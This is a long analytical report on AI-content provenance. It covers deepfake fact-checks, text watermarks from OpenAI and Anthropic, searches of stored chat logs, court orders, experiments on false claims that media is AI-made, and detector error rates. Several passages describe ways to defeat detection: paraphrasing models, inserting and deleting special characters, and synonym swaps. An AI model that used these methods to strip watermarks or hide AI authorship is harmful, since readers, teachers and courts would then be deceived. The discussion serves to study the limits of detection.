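An editor has no evidence rules to apply and cannot make anyone hand over a phone, but can still put the strongest evidence first. In October 2026, for example, a video on X appeared to show the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, falling face first off a stage. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Australian PM Collapsing, Falling Face First Into The Ground* (2026), dated the same day as the post, rejected it as fake.

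The check starts from the original post, in which the account wrote that Albanese had collapsed while receiving a foreign delegation and asked whether the cause was a health crisis or an assassination attempt. The account gave no location or source for the footage. The setting resembled Albanese's arrival in Fiji that day for a meeting of Pacific leaders, where he was a visitor, although the caption described him as the host.

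Lead Stories then looked for other footage of the event. In APT News's YouTube video of the arrival, Albanese approaches the stage at 28 seconds and never falls. A fall on that stage would have been international news, so Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News. It found several real falls by Albanese, but none that matched the clip.

The people shown in a video can often settle whether it is real, or at least give an account that someone can test. Lead Stories doesn't report asking Albanese's office or anyone else at the airport. Asking would have been a sensible extra step, though the footage would still be the better evidence, since a prime minister's staff might deny a real collapse.

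Lead Stories also pointed to the clip's rigid body and misshapen, thin-fingered hands, and ran it through a classifier, Hive Moderation, which rated it 98.8% likely to be AI-made. The APT footage and the absence of any news report would still have been strong evidence against the clip if the classifier had given it a low score. With only the score and the hands, Lead Stories' case would have resembled the one against Netanyahu's genuine briefing, where viewers also relied on a hand that looked wrong. Lead Stories could also have checked for Google's watermark in the Gemini app.

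This method requires footage from other cameras. When a newsroom has only one clip or a private audio recording, it may need forensic experts, whom few newsrooms employ. WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects journalists and fact-checkers with specialists who analyse suspect media. Experts can also explain a detection tool's results, as the teams that examined Netanyahu's café clip could with the tools' false alarms.

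Such help takes time, but an editor who cannot wait can still report what is known, say which checks are under way, and avoid repeating an accusation that nobody has given a reason for.

### What courts and editors need from AI companies

Farid has proposed that AI companies store a fingerprint of every image they generate, according to a Government Technology report on a webinar for lawyers. When a disputed image reaches a court or social media, someone could then ask the company, "Is this one of yours?" Whether or not companies keep such records, judges and editors need someone to ask. Companies could start by naming a contact for disputes and publishing a response time. Editors need this more than courts do, because only courts can order a company to respond.

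The company should include a written statement of method with its answer, identifying the exact file it tested, the tool and version it used, and the type of evidence behind the result. The statement should also explain what a negative result does not rule out. The downloadable, signed results in the EU's code of practice would provide some of this information, but not an explanation a jury could follow.

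In American courts, a written certificate can establish that a printout came from the company's system. According to the note to draft Rule 707, the certificate would not make the result reliable, so the company would also need to supply the system's error rates. A single average is not enough, because the disputed item may be a short clip that several apps have compressed. False positive and false negative rates for similar material are more useful. Someone outside the company should preferably measure them, because an AI company may have its own reasons to deny that its product made a harmful fake.

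Someone must also be able to explain the figures and answer questions about them. The committee worries that an opposing lawyer cannot cross-examine an AI system, and Canadian judges are to look for a person who takes responsibility for the evidence. An AI company could address both concerns by training a few employees to testify about its detector, including when it fails. The same employees could brief reporters on the record, so that an editor can attribute the result to a person and ask what else might explain it.

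## View four: labs should attribute little and protect users' records

Supporters of the fourth view think AI companies should attribute little text to their systems and keep users' records out of arguments about who wrote what. Most people who rely on watermark results will be employers, teachers and editors, not judges. An expert who presents a result in court has to answer questions about it, but a job applicant whose cover letter carries a watermark may never learn that anybody checked.

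### How an accurate mark can mislead

The companies themselves admit that a watermark proves little about a writer. Anthropic writes that a watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and that it cannot separate text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号* (China Science Daily), 樊 (2026) reports that Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain paper, calls a watermark a clue that cannot show how much of a passage a person wrote.

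Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes an analyst who works in English as a second language, spends a week on the research and the argument, then asks a chatbot to make the prose sound natural. The model may choose every word, in which case the report carries as strong a mark as one the model made up from a single-line prompt. Bologa expects employers to conclude that the employee did not write the report, publishers to doubt an author's manuscript, and recruiters to discount a writing sample.

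In each of these cases the detector is correct, but the reader mistakes a finding about a tool for a finding about a person. A lower false positive rate would therefore not help the analyst.

Evasion makes the mark even weaker evidence of cheating. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out that a determined cheat can swap in synonyms or have a second AI reword the text. As an invented example, suppose 100 students hand in essays worded entirely by Claude. Sixty wrote a full draft and asked Claude to improve the English, while forty just typed in the question. If thirty of those forty then remove the mark with a rewording tool, a detector that reads the mark perfectly will flag 70 essays, 60 of them by students who did their own thinking.

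Someone in this position also has trouble contesting the result. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, observes that a writer cannot independently confirm the result or even see whether a mark is there. Classifiers already cause similar distress. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) reported on writers who say they were falsely accused and do not know what triggered the result. Some fear losing work before they can prove the detector wrong. But a writer can at least pay to test a draft with a commercial classifier, as Kimberly Gasuras did, whereas neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets an accused writer use its text detector.

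### OpenAI's caution about text

OpenAI first tried a classifier, which it released in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, partly to help counter false claims that a human had written AI-generated text. In OpenAI's own tests, the tool labelled only 26% of AI-written text as likely AI-written, and it mislabelled 9% of human writing the same way. OpenAI warned people not to base decisions mainly on the result. It withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a note on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

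A watermark was more promising. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's had been ready for about a year and that the company had argued internally over whether to release it. According to The Decoder's summary, insiders claimed the watermark was 99.9% effective given enough text, but it is unclear from that figure how often the detector would flag human writing.

On 4 August, the day of the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI explained its hesitation in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had prioritized audio and images because people generally consider them riskier. It said that the text watermark survived local paraphrasing but not translation or rewording by another model. A user could also remove the watermark by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. Deleting them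 changes the preceding tokens from which the detector computes its numbers.

OpenAI's other reason was fairness. Its research suggested that a watermark could affect some groups more than others. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes its example that people who rely on AI for help with English as a second language might face stigma. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since many users had said they would switch to a rival without a watermark. Economy Middle East adds that most of those surveyed thought an imperfect tool could lead to false accusations against honest students. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. The *Journal* also reported that a worldwide survey commissioned by OpenAI found four-to-one support for a detection tool.

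The AI Act then took this decision away from OpenAI in Europe. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, still calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". According to Rijo, the company chose not to make the watermark a global default so that it could learn from real use, and it approves applications for the detector case by case.

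This is close to the fourth view, at least for text. But the regional limit does not protect people who write in English as a second language, the group OpenAI worried about in 2024, because they are most of the people who write in English in the European Union.

For images and audio, by contrast, OpenAI lets anyone check a file. Treating them differently from text is defensible. Bologa, who is sceptical of text marks, sees good reason to mark a cloned voice or a fabricated photograph, because people who believe one are deceived about an event. A mark on an analyst's report usually doesn't help the reader judge whether the report is true.

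### Objections to Anthropic's worldwide mark

Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to mark text from supported models in every country provoked the angriest response. Many users cancelled their subscriptions, according to Monash Lens. John Gruber criticized the decision on his long-running technology blog, Daring Fireball, in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*.

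Gruber's first complaint is that marked text must be worse. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool that picks between them to make text traceable has stopped serving its user, even in a private chat that nobody else will read.

That conclusion doesn't hold for Anthropic's method. Gruber describes a scheme that sorts words into favoured and disfavoured lists and makes the favoured ones more likely. SynthID-Text has no such lists and instead changes where the randomness comes from. An unmarked model would also have chosen between "grey" and "overcast" at random. Gruber's doubts about Google's evidence are more reasonable, since few people would give an answer a thumbs-down over one slightly inferior word. Anthropic also cites a study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

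Gruber's objection to secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic had written that the watermark lets "you" check a text, and Gruber replied that only Anthropic could. The investor Bill Gurley made the same point, saying that the company would become "judge, jury, and prosecutor", according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). Anthropic has since let approved organisations use its detector.

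Critics also complain that the mark applies too broadly. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to tidy up, translate or format their releases could add an AI watermark to them. The AI Act does not require marking when a system only assists with standard editing, and the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Anthropic builds the mark into the model, so corrected text is marked just as a first draft is.

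Light proofreading should leave little trace. When Claude returns somebody's paragraph with two commas moved, it copies nearly every word, so the key can affect almost none of the word choices. The Next Web notes that the mark is therefore weakest in the use the law exempts. Gruber's fear that nobody can safely use Claude to proofread again looks exaggerated, but the concern is justified for translation, where Claude picks every word, and for thorough rewriting. Writers working in a second language are likely to need both.

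The programmer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, objects that the mark "risks concentrating suspicion on ordinary and assistive users while remaining weakest against deliberate deception". Lilian Edwards, a law professor, accepts much of this but does not blame Anthropic. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), she argues that what people infer from a mark is a matter of social norms, and that Anthropic has been open about the mark's limits. She adds that marks would lose most of their use if the law allowed them only on wholly AI-made text, because their purpose is to alert readers that AI may have been involved. She compares a mark to a car's registration, which identifies the keeper but not necessarily the driver.

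She advises anyone whose reputation a Claude mark would destroy to avoid Claude altogether. A novelist can follow that advice more easily than an analyst whose employer requires polished English. Edwards, for her part, worries that platforms will start treating a mark, or the lack of one, as a sign that content is deceptive or unlawful. A UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 found that no major platform was yet filtering content this way.

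### The harm of concealment

One online commenter had no sympathy for the users who complained, writing that the only reason to object to watermarks was "to lie to people". Monash Lens calls this reaction understandable, since wanting AI's help while hiding it is somewhat self-serving.

Concealing AI use also harms people. Bologa cites University of Reading research in which 94% of fully AI-written exam answers submitted in real assessments went undetected. Students who wrote their own answers were competing with these for grades. Readers may also want to know whether an essay reflects somebody's thinking, and a company that stays silent to protect the writer decides for them that they won't find out.

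Concealment also adds to the stigma. The Nobel Prize-winning novelist Olga Tokarczuk faced a backlash after mentioning that she had asked a chatbot how to develop an idea beautifully, and she later said that she used AI only for research. Other writers will have learned to keep quiet about their own use. If marks showed how many respectable people use these tools, "AI-generated" might become a neutral description, as The Decoder suggested in 2024. But that is only a hope, and the first writers whom a detector identified would be exposed to the stigma before anyone knew whether it would fade.

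The strongest objection to the fourth view is that accusations continue when a lab stays silent. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023, but platforms and universities kept using other companies' classifiers, one of which helped to end Gasuras's work. A provider that holds back a better test may leave accused people facing a worse one. But Gasuras could tell people that commercial classifiers make mistakes, whereas a match from the AI company itself sounds final. The case for restraint is therefore strongest where nobody will hear the writer's side, and much weaker in a court or a formal university hearing.

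### How a record search works

A company that had kept its outputs could search them for the disputed text. Kalpesh Krishna, Yixiao Song and colleagues proposed this method in 2023, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Their paraphrasing model cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, a well-known detector, from 70% to under 5% at a false positive rate of 1%. They reasoned that paraphrasing changes a passage's words but has to keep its meaning, so a company could compare the meaning of the disputed text with that of its stored outputs.

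In their proposal, the company stores every answer its model gives. Software turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone submits a disputed passage c, the software makes a vector for that too and compares it with each stored answer y₁, y₂ and so on. The score is the best result of all these comparisons:

score(c) = max over i of (c · yᵢ) / (|c| |yᵢ|)

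Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way, as the vectors for a passage and its exact copy do. The company reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold, set so that only 1% of human-written passages would exceed it.

The researchers also tried a conventional keyword search, which gives the most weight to shared words that are rare in the database. A shared mention of an obscure treaty, for example, counts for more than a shared "the". With 15 million stored answers, the method found between 80% and 97% of the paraphrased passages, depending on the test.

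ChatGPT would fill a database of 15 million answers in under nine minutes, since OpenAI said in July 2025 that users were sending it 2.5 billion prompts a day. A passage's score is its best match anywhere in the database, so a larger database makes accidental matches more likely. If 15 million answers produce a false match for 1% of human passages, and each answer has the same independent chance of causing one, then 1.5 billion answers would produce a false match for 63% of those passages. Real answers overlap, so the rise would be slower, and Krishna and colleagues saw only a small loss in detection accuracy as their database grew. Still, a company would have to raise the score required for a match, which would miss some paraphrases, or search only answers from a particular week or account.

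Popular assignments can also produce false matches. If thousands of students ask a model for an essay on the causes of the First World War, the database will contain something close to almost any competent essay on the subject, including one written without AI.

### What a match would prove

A watermark match shows only that a company's system probably handled the text. A stored conversation could also show the time, the account and the prompt. It could show that the analyst submitted a complete draft and got back a smoother version, or that they asked for a report in one line. Text watermarks are unfair because they don't show how much the person contributed, which a record search can. A record search also works on text with no room for a watermark, such as a short paragraph or a mathematical proof.

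But a search of the company's records can also mislead. Someone can paste a stranger's article into a chatbot and ask it to correct the spelling. The records will then contain an output almost identical to the article, although a human wrote the article. A malicious accuser could do this deliberately and then demand a search. The record's timestamp would expose the trick if the article had already been published, but not if the accuser was an editor or teacher who had seen an unpublished draft. Whoever runs the search therefore has to read the prompt as well as the output.

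A search that finds nothing proves even less. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it normally removes deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, and that it keeps nothing from business customers with a zero-retention agreement. Someone who plans to deny using ChatGPT can delete the chat and wait a month. The text may also have come from another company's model or from one running on the writer's own computer, which leaves no record with any provider.

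To close the first of these gaps, companies would have to keep chats that users have asked them to delete. Logging is optional under the EU's code of practice, so a provider that deletes chats promptly can still meet its commitments. Still, Stanford researchers who reviewed the privacy policies of six American AI developers found that all six used customers' chats for training by default and that some kept them indefinitely, The Next Web reports. But a user who lets a company train on a conversation has not agreed to let the company check it on behalf of a suspicious employer.

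A company could keep fingerprints instead of the text, as Hany Farid proposes for images. For text, it might store a code for each run of, say, eight words. Copied passages would then match, and nobody could read the conversations directly. But paraphrased text wouldn't match, and without the prompt, the company could no longer tell whether the chatbot had written a passage or only edited it. Anyone holding a suspect text could also still find out whether it had passed through the chatbot, which is the disclosure that matters most in a dispute.

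### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court may demand whatever a company stores. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar claims. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

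The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free and paid, and most business use through the API. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to break its promises to users. One user asked to join the case and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang refused the request, replying that a company keeping data for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

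The two sides later agreed to end it, and Wang approved the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could go back to deleting chats from 26 September, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. The two sides also disputed how much of the stored material the publishers could see. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, then argued that it should hand over only the relevant ones. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein agreed in January 2026. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps.

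The case was about copyright, but it matters for any proposal to search users' records. For more than four months, chats that users deleted were not erased as usual, and most of the people affected had no connection with the lawsuit. An archive built to settle disputes over essays could face similar demands in a divorce or a criminal investigation.

### Court orders and requests from the public

Courts also impose limits that a company would struggle to reproduce on its own. A judge decided that the ChatGPT logs were relevant, OpenAI had the chance to object, and a protective order restricts what the publishers' lawyers may do with the sample. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported that investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify the user behind particular prompts, which a suspect in a child abuse investigation had described to an undercover agent. This was effectively a record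 search, and the investigators needed a judge's permission for it.

When a member of the public emails a paragraph and asks whether ChatGPT wrote it, the company cannot easily tell a worried teacher from a manager trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint. Even without the account name, a "yes" with a date might be enough to identify the writer if only three employees knew about the matter in the complaint. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that a public service for searching a model's past outputs would partly expose what other users had generated, since anyone could keep submitting guesses.

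A watermark check poses much less of this risk because the company needs only the text and the key, not the conversation. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected to Claude's watermark, citing "your right to private thoughts free of a digital trail", but his objection applies more to stored chats than to a watermark, which contains nothing about the user.

Unlike an outsider, an account holder can already download their own ChatGPT history, and European data protection law gives them a right to a copy of their personal data. The analyst could use these records to show an employer the original draft and the request to improve its English. A company could strengthen that evidence by signing the exported conversation, so the employer would know nobody had altered it. A signed export would not help a writer who never used a chatbot, because someone who used a second account could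 also show an empty history.

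## Does falsely blaming AI work?

If false claims that content was made by AI change people's minds, an AI company needs to answer them quickly and publicly, because a result that reaches a few approved experts a week later may come too late to matter. If people ignore the claims, the company can answer slowly or not at all. Several groups of researchers have tested this by showing participants a genuine recording or a true report, adding a false claim that it is fake, and measuring what participants think afterwards.

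### Denying a written report and denying a video

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In two of the experiments, some participants watched the video and others read a transcript. In the other three, everyone read text. Participants then saw a response that the researchers had written in the politician's name, though in most of the experiments some saw no response.

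The false denials followed two strategies that the researchers had seen real politicians use. In "informational uncertainty", the politician stresses that nobody can be sure what is true any more. The Syrian president Bashar al-Assad did this when he dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". In "oppositional rallying", the politician blames political enemies and invites supporters to unite behind them. Participants then rated how willing they were to support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate to them, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

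Both strategies worked against written reports. Across four experiments, uncertainty raised support by an average of 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and rallying by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and political psychologists call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the story and no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among the politician's own party and by 0.17 even among the opposing party.

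Neither strategy had a detectable effect against video in February 2021. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, the uncertainty strategy again had no detectable effect, but rallying raised support by 0.14.

Schiff and colleagues had expected people to find video harder to dismiss, because it resembles what they would see for themselves. They also note that the politician only had to deny the story and call it misinformation after the transcript, but had to allege a deepfake after the video, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one.

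A politician who denies a newspaper's account of a speech has not blamed AI for anything, and an AI company could not use a watermark or stored output to check whether the account is right. The large effects in these experiments are therefore evidence about denials in general. Only the video results test the effect of falsely blaming AI, and most of them are null.

Another of the experiments, which had 2,996 participants and used only written reports, compared the uncertainty claim with two older responses to a scandal, an apology and a plain denial. The uncertainty claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It earned 0.06 more than the denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so politicians may gain little by adding talk of misinformation to a denial.

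It is also unclear how the denials work. In the last experiment, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had really said the words, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after rallying. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question about belief, found no clear change. Some people may reward a politician for fighting back without believing the denial.

### A larger effect for video

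Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that false claims of AI fakery don't work against video. Half of the clips in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. So in early 2024 the researchers recruited people through German-language social media and showed them unfamiliar American footage of a state legislator slurring and pausing during a speech. Some saw Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and others saw Robin Comey, a Democrat from Connecticut. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Each participant then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. The researchers analysed answers from 182 people after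 removing careless ones.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read the deepfake claim rated Phelan's leadership ability 4.39 on average, while those who read the apology rated it 2.97. Comey's averages were 4.07 and 3.01. The gap is about one standard deviation, several times larger than any effect Schiff and colleagues found.

Participants also rated how likely it was that the video was technically manipulated, with 4 meaning undecided. The deepfake claim raised this rating by 0.94 points, and each additional point was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.20 points of the total gap of 1.22, so by this estimate the belief that the video was fake explains only about a sixth of the benefit.

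The apology probably explains some of the rest, because a politician who apologises for being drunk at work admits to it. Every group in Grohmann and colleagues' study read a response, so it is unclear how much the denial helped and how much the apology hurt. They chose an apology because it was the usual response to damning footage before deepfakes. Donald Trump, for example, apologised within hours when the *Access Hollywood* tape came out in 2016, and reportedly suggested only the following year that it was not authentic.

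The apology also did not convince people that the footage was genuine. Viewers of the Phelan video rated it 4.09 on average for manipulation, or roughly undecided, even though they had just read a statement accepting that it was real. Slurred speech may be unusually easy to doubt, especially for people listening in a second language.

False claims did not lower general trust in the media in either study, compared with silence in the American experiments and with an apology in the German one. Grohmann and colleagues did find that people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media slightly less (a correlation of −0.20), but their distrust may have come first. In the American experiments, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty claim than after an apology. The apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press got the story right.

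### Why the video results differ

The choice of comparison group can explain only part of the gap. When Schiff and colleagues also compared a false claim with an apology, the false claim's advantage was 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of the German figure. Their experiment used written reports, so the match is not exact, but the result suggests that other differences matter too.

The German and American results may differ partly because the studies used different scandals. Drunkenness at work bears directly on the ability to lead, which the German participants rated. An offensive remark may not, and some voters will forgive it or agree with it. The audiences also differed. The Americans were judging politicians from parties they already liked or disliked, whereas the Germans had no vote and no reason to care. People with few prior opinions are easier to sway, so the German result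 may overstate what a candidate would gain among actual voters.

Growing awareness of AI is the explanation that should worry AI companies most, because it implies that false claims will keep getting more effective. The share of Schiff and colleagues' participants who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and rallying claims began to work against video in the same period. But the later experiment used a different recruitment company and took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. The uncertainty claim, which relies most directly on the idea that anything could be fake, still did not work against video in 2022. Grohmann and colleagues found a large effect for that kind of claim in 2024. Public opinion may have changed after ChatGPT appeared, but the differences in scandal and audience would explain the result equally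 well.

More recent studies measure how suspicious people are before anyone makes an accusation. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) analyses 960 judgements of 96 short videos, collected from paid online workers in October 2025. The workers rarely called a genuine video manipulated, and most of their errors were missed fakes. People doubted genuine political photographs more often. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* reports that 1,800 people judged images from social media, half of them AI-made, and labelled 59% as AI. They wrongly called 36% of the genuine photographs AI-made, and did so more often when the picture clashed with their party views.

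The first of these studies used videos from research datasets published in 2022 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of how people treat political clips online now. Still, the contrast suggests that people are more likely to believe a false claim that a photograph is AI-made than the same claim about a video.

### When somebody else makes the accusation

In the experiments so far, the politician in the video is the one who claims it is fake. In many real disputes, a stranger makes that claim, often citing apparent evidence. For example, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, describes an X user who cited a result from the detection tool Hive to claim that Netanyahu's café video was fake.

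Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested a similar tactic on 788 Dutch adults. All watched a genuine clip of Frans Timmermans, then a European commissioner, promoting the EU's Green Deal. Some then read a fabricated fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that the climate lobby had used AI to put words in Timmermans's mouth.

The fact-check calling the video inaccurate and the one calling it a deepfake made it less credible by about the same amount, although participants found the deepfake accusation less believable. In a pretest with 108 people, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without a fact-check, 3.84 with the inaccuracy version and 3.78 with the deepfake version. Someone who wants to discredit a recording may therefore only need to raise doubt, and a lab that refutes the accusation may not remove that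 doubt.

The researchers questioned the same people three days later. Those who had read a fact-check on the first day still found the video less credible than people who had never seen one. The false claim also worked on people who first read it three days after watching. Support for the Green Deal did not differ significantly between the groups in either round. Most Dutch people had settled views on climate policy, so this result doesn't rule out an effect on a less familiar issue or on a politician's reputation.

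The results were somewhat noisy. Before the second round, three groups had watched the video without a fact-check, yet two of them differed significantly in how credible they found it. The deepfake group's rating was significantly lower than those of two of these groups, but not the third's.

Two further studies suggest that believing AI made something does harm even when the belief is false. Researchers at the University of Zurich put "AI-generated" labels on headlines in tests with nearly 2,000 people. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"*, people trusted and shared labelled headlines less even when a human had written them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct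 this. Those who made the mistake were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated its quality lower by a similar amount.

Who makes the claim may matter. Goldstein and Lohn expect voters to discount a candidate's own denial because the motive is obvious, and suggest that messengers who appear objective might be believed most. They offer this as a question for research. A fake fact-check is made to look objective, but Hameleers and Marquart did not compare it with a denial from Timmermans himself.

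None of these experiments reproduced a dispute between rival camps, in which one side calls a recording fake and the other defends it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines such a setting in Sudan. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-made recording in which the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. People who responded to the post generally rejected it, but mostly because it clashed with their politics. Some accepted the recording as real and disputed only the presenter's account of what it meant. A technical finding about the file would not address such people's reasons for their opinions.

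### What happens after a rebuttal

In April 2021, Schiff and colleagues gave some participants the politician's uncertainty claim followed by a statement from fact-checkers rejecting it. The claim alone had raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and the gain disappeared with the fact-check. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since there was little gain to remove. The test was also limited to a written report of the scandal and a fact-check that came immediately after the denial.

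Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, studied the opposite case, in which the scandal is fake. Among 2,085 participants, invented videos of sex, corruption or prejudice scandals substantially harmed politicians' reputations, while invented text did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Schiff and colleagues suspect that honest denials of video are no more persuasive than false ones. If they are right, a politician who truthfully denies such a video may need an AI company to find the company's watermark in it.

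Researchers have also tested proof-of-origin labels on pictures that nobody had disputed. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed news previews to 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States in late 2024. Adding Content Credentials made the pictures seem more credible and raised trust in the outlet. But most of the articles were about finance and economics, chosen to avoid controversy, and every picture was genuine, so the study couldn't test whether the labels help people tell real pictures from fake ones.

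An earlier experiment with 595 British and American participants, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), showed provenance information in a social media feed. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this usually made people's judgements more accurate, but in a minority of cases, often involving honest pictures or videos, it made them less accurate. Some of the records shown were marked "incomplete". A genuine picture edited in software that does not support the standard could easily get that mark, and an accuser could point to it.

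### A test of a lab's own statement

None of these experiments followed a false AI claim with a statement from an AI company. To test whether such a statement helps, a company could pay independent researchers to show participants a damaging clip, followed by the politician's claim that AI made it. Some participants would see nothing more, while others would also see the company's statement, a journalist's fact-check that includes footage from a second camera, or both. Another group would see only the clip, to show how much the denial helped the politician.

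Half of the clips should be genuine and half should be AI-made without any mark the company can detect. The company would truthfully say of both kinds that it found no sign of its own tools. Suppose that 60% of people believe the genuine clip and 40% believe the fake one without this statement, and that 70% and 50% do with it. The statement would then have helped a forger as much as an honest witness. If instead belief in the genuine clip rose to 70% while belief in the fake stayed at 40%, the statement would have helped people tell them apart. Adding a few AI-made clips that do carry the company's mark would show whether a positive result also persuades people.

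The wording of the company's statement should vary. One version could report only that the company found nothing, and another could add that a different company's system might have made the clip. A third could give a percentage, although journalists quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* said a 70% confidence rating was no use to them. Some participants should get the statement at once and others five days later, the time BOOM took to publish its experts' findings on the café video. Some should also read a reply from the politician's allies accusing the company of bias. After two weeks, the researchers would ask participants again whether they believed the clip and would vote for the politician.

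Such an experiment needs many people, because the effects may be small. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 16 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. Grohmann and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.4, which takes about 100 people per group. Rallying against video gained 0.14, which takes about 800. A statement that cancelled half of that gain would need about 3,300 people per group, more than any of the single experiments by Schiff and colleagues had in one group.

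The researchers could film actors as invented candidates with party labels to avoid making deepfakes of real politicians. Schiff and colleagues used only former politicians to avoid influencing elections, and told participants afterwards which statements were invented. Using actors would be somewhat less realistic because participants would have no loyalty to the candidates themselves, so a second round with former politicians and genuine clips would be a useful check.

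If the statement worked when issued on the first day but not on the fifth, the company would need staff on call during elections. If it made people more likely to believe both real and fake clips, the company should stop giving the public negative results without context and give them to editors and courts, who can weigh them against other evidence.

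## How much does a detection result prove?

Suppose a company tells an editor that its detector found the company's watermark in a disputed article. How much this should change the editor's mind depends on how often the detector finds a watermark that is there, how often it reports one that isn't, and how likely it already seemed that the company's model wrote the article. OpenAI published estimates of the first two when it launched its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026, but the editor has to estimate the third.

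### OpenAI's error rates

OpenAI set its detector to flag about one unmarked passage in a hundred. Rijo reports that at that setting it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It detected the watermark substantially less often in mathematics, where a model has fewer ways to word an answer. These figures are for unedited text. 樊 reports a test of 400-token passages in which replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

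Small edits do this much damage because each changed token also spoils the scores of the next few. If each score depended on the token and the two before it, changing a tenth of the tokens at random would leave 0.9³, or 73%, of the scores intact, and changing a quarter would leave 0.75³, or 42%.

The effect on detection depends on how far the total score is above the average for unmarked text. At a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is 2.3 standard deviations above that average, and marked passages must score about 3.7 above it on average for the detector to catch 92% of them. With 73% of the signal left, the average score of marked passages falls to 2.7 and the detector catches about 65%. With 42% left, it falls to 1.6 and the detector catches about 23%. Both estimates are close to OpenAI's results, although textGrain may use a different number of preceding tokens.

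A longer text can make up for some of this loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee treat editing as leaving the watermark on only a fraction of the tokens. They prove that if the model's word choices stay equally uncertain, the watermark remains detectable as long as that fraction shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the length of the text. So in a text 100 times as long, the watermark can be detected from a surviving fraction about a tenth as large.

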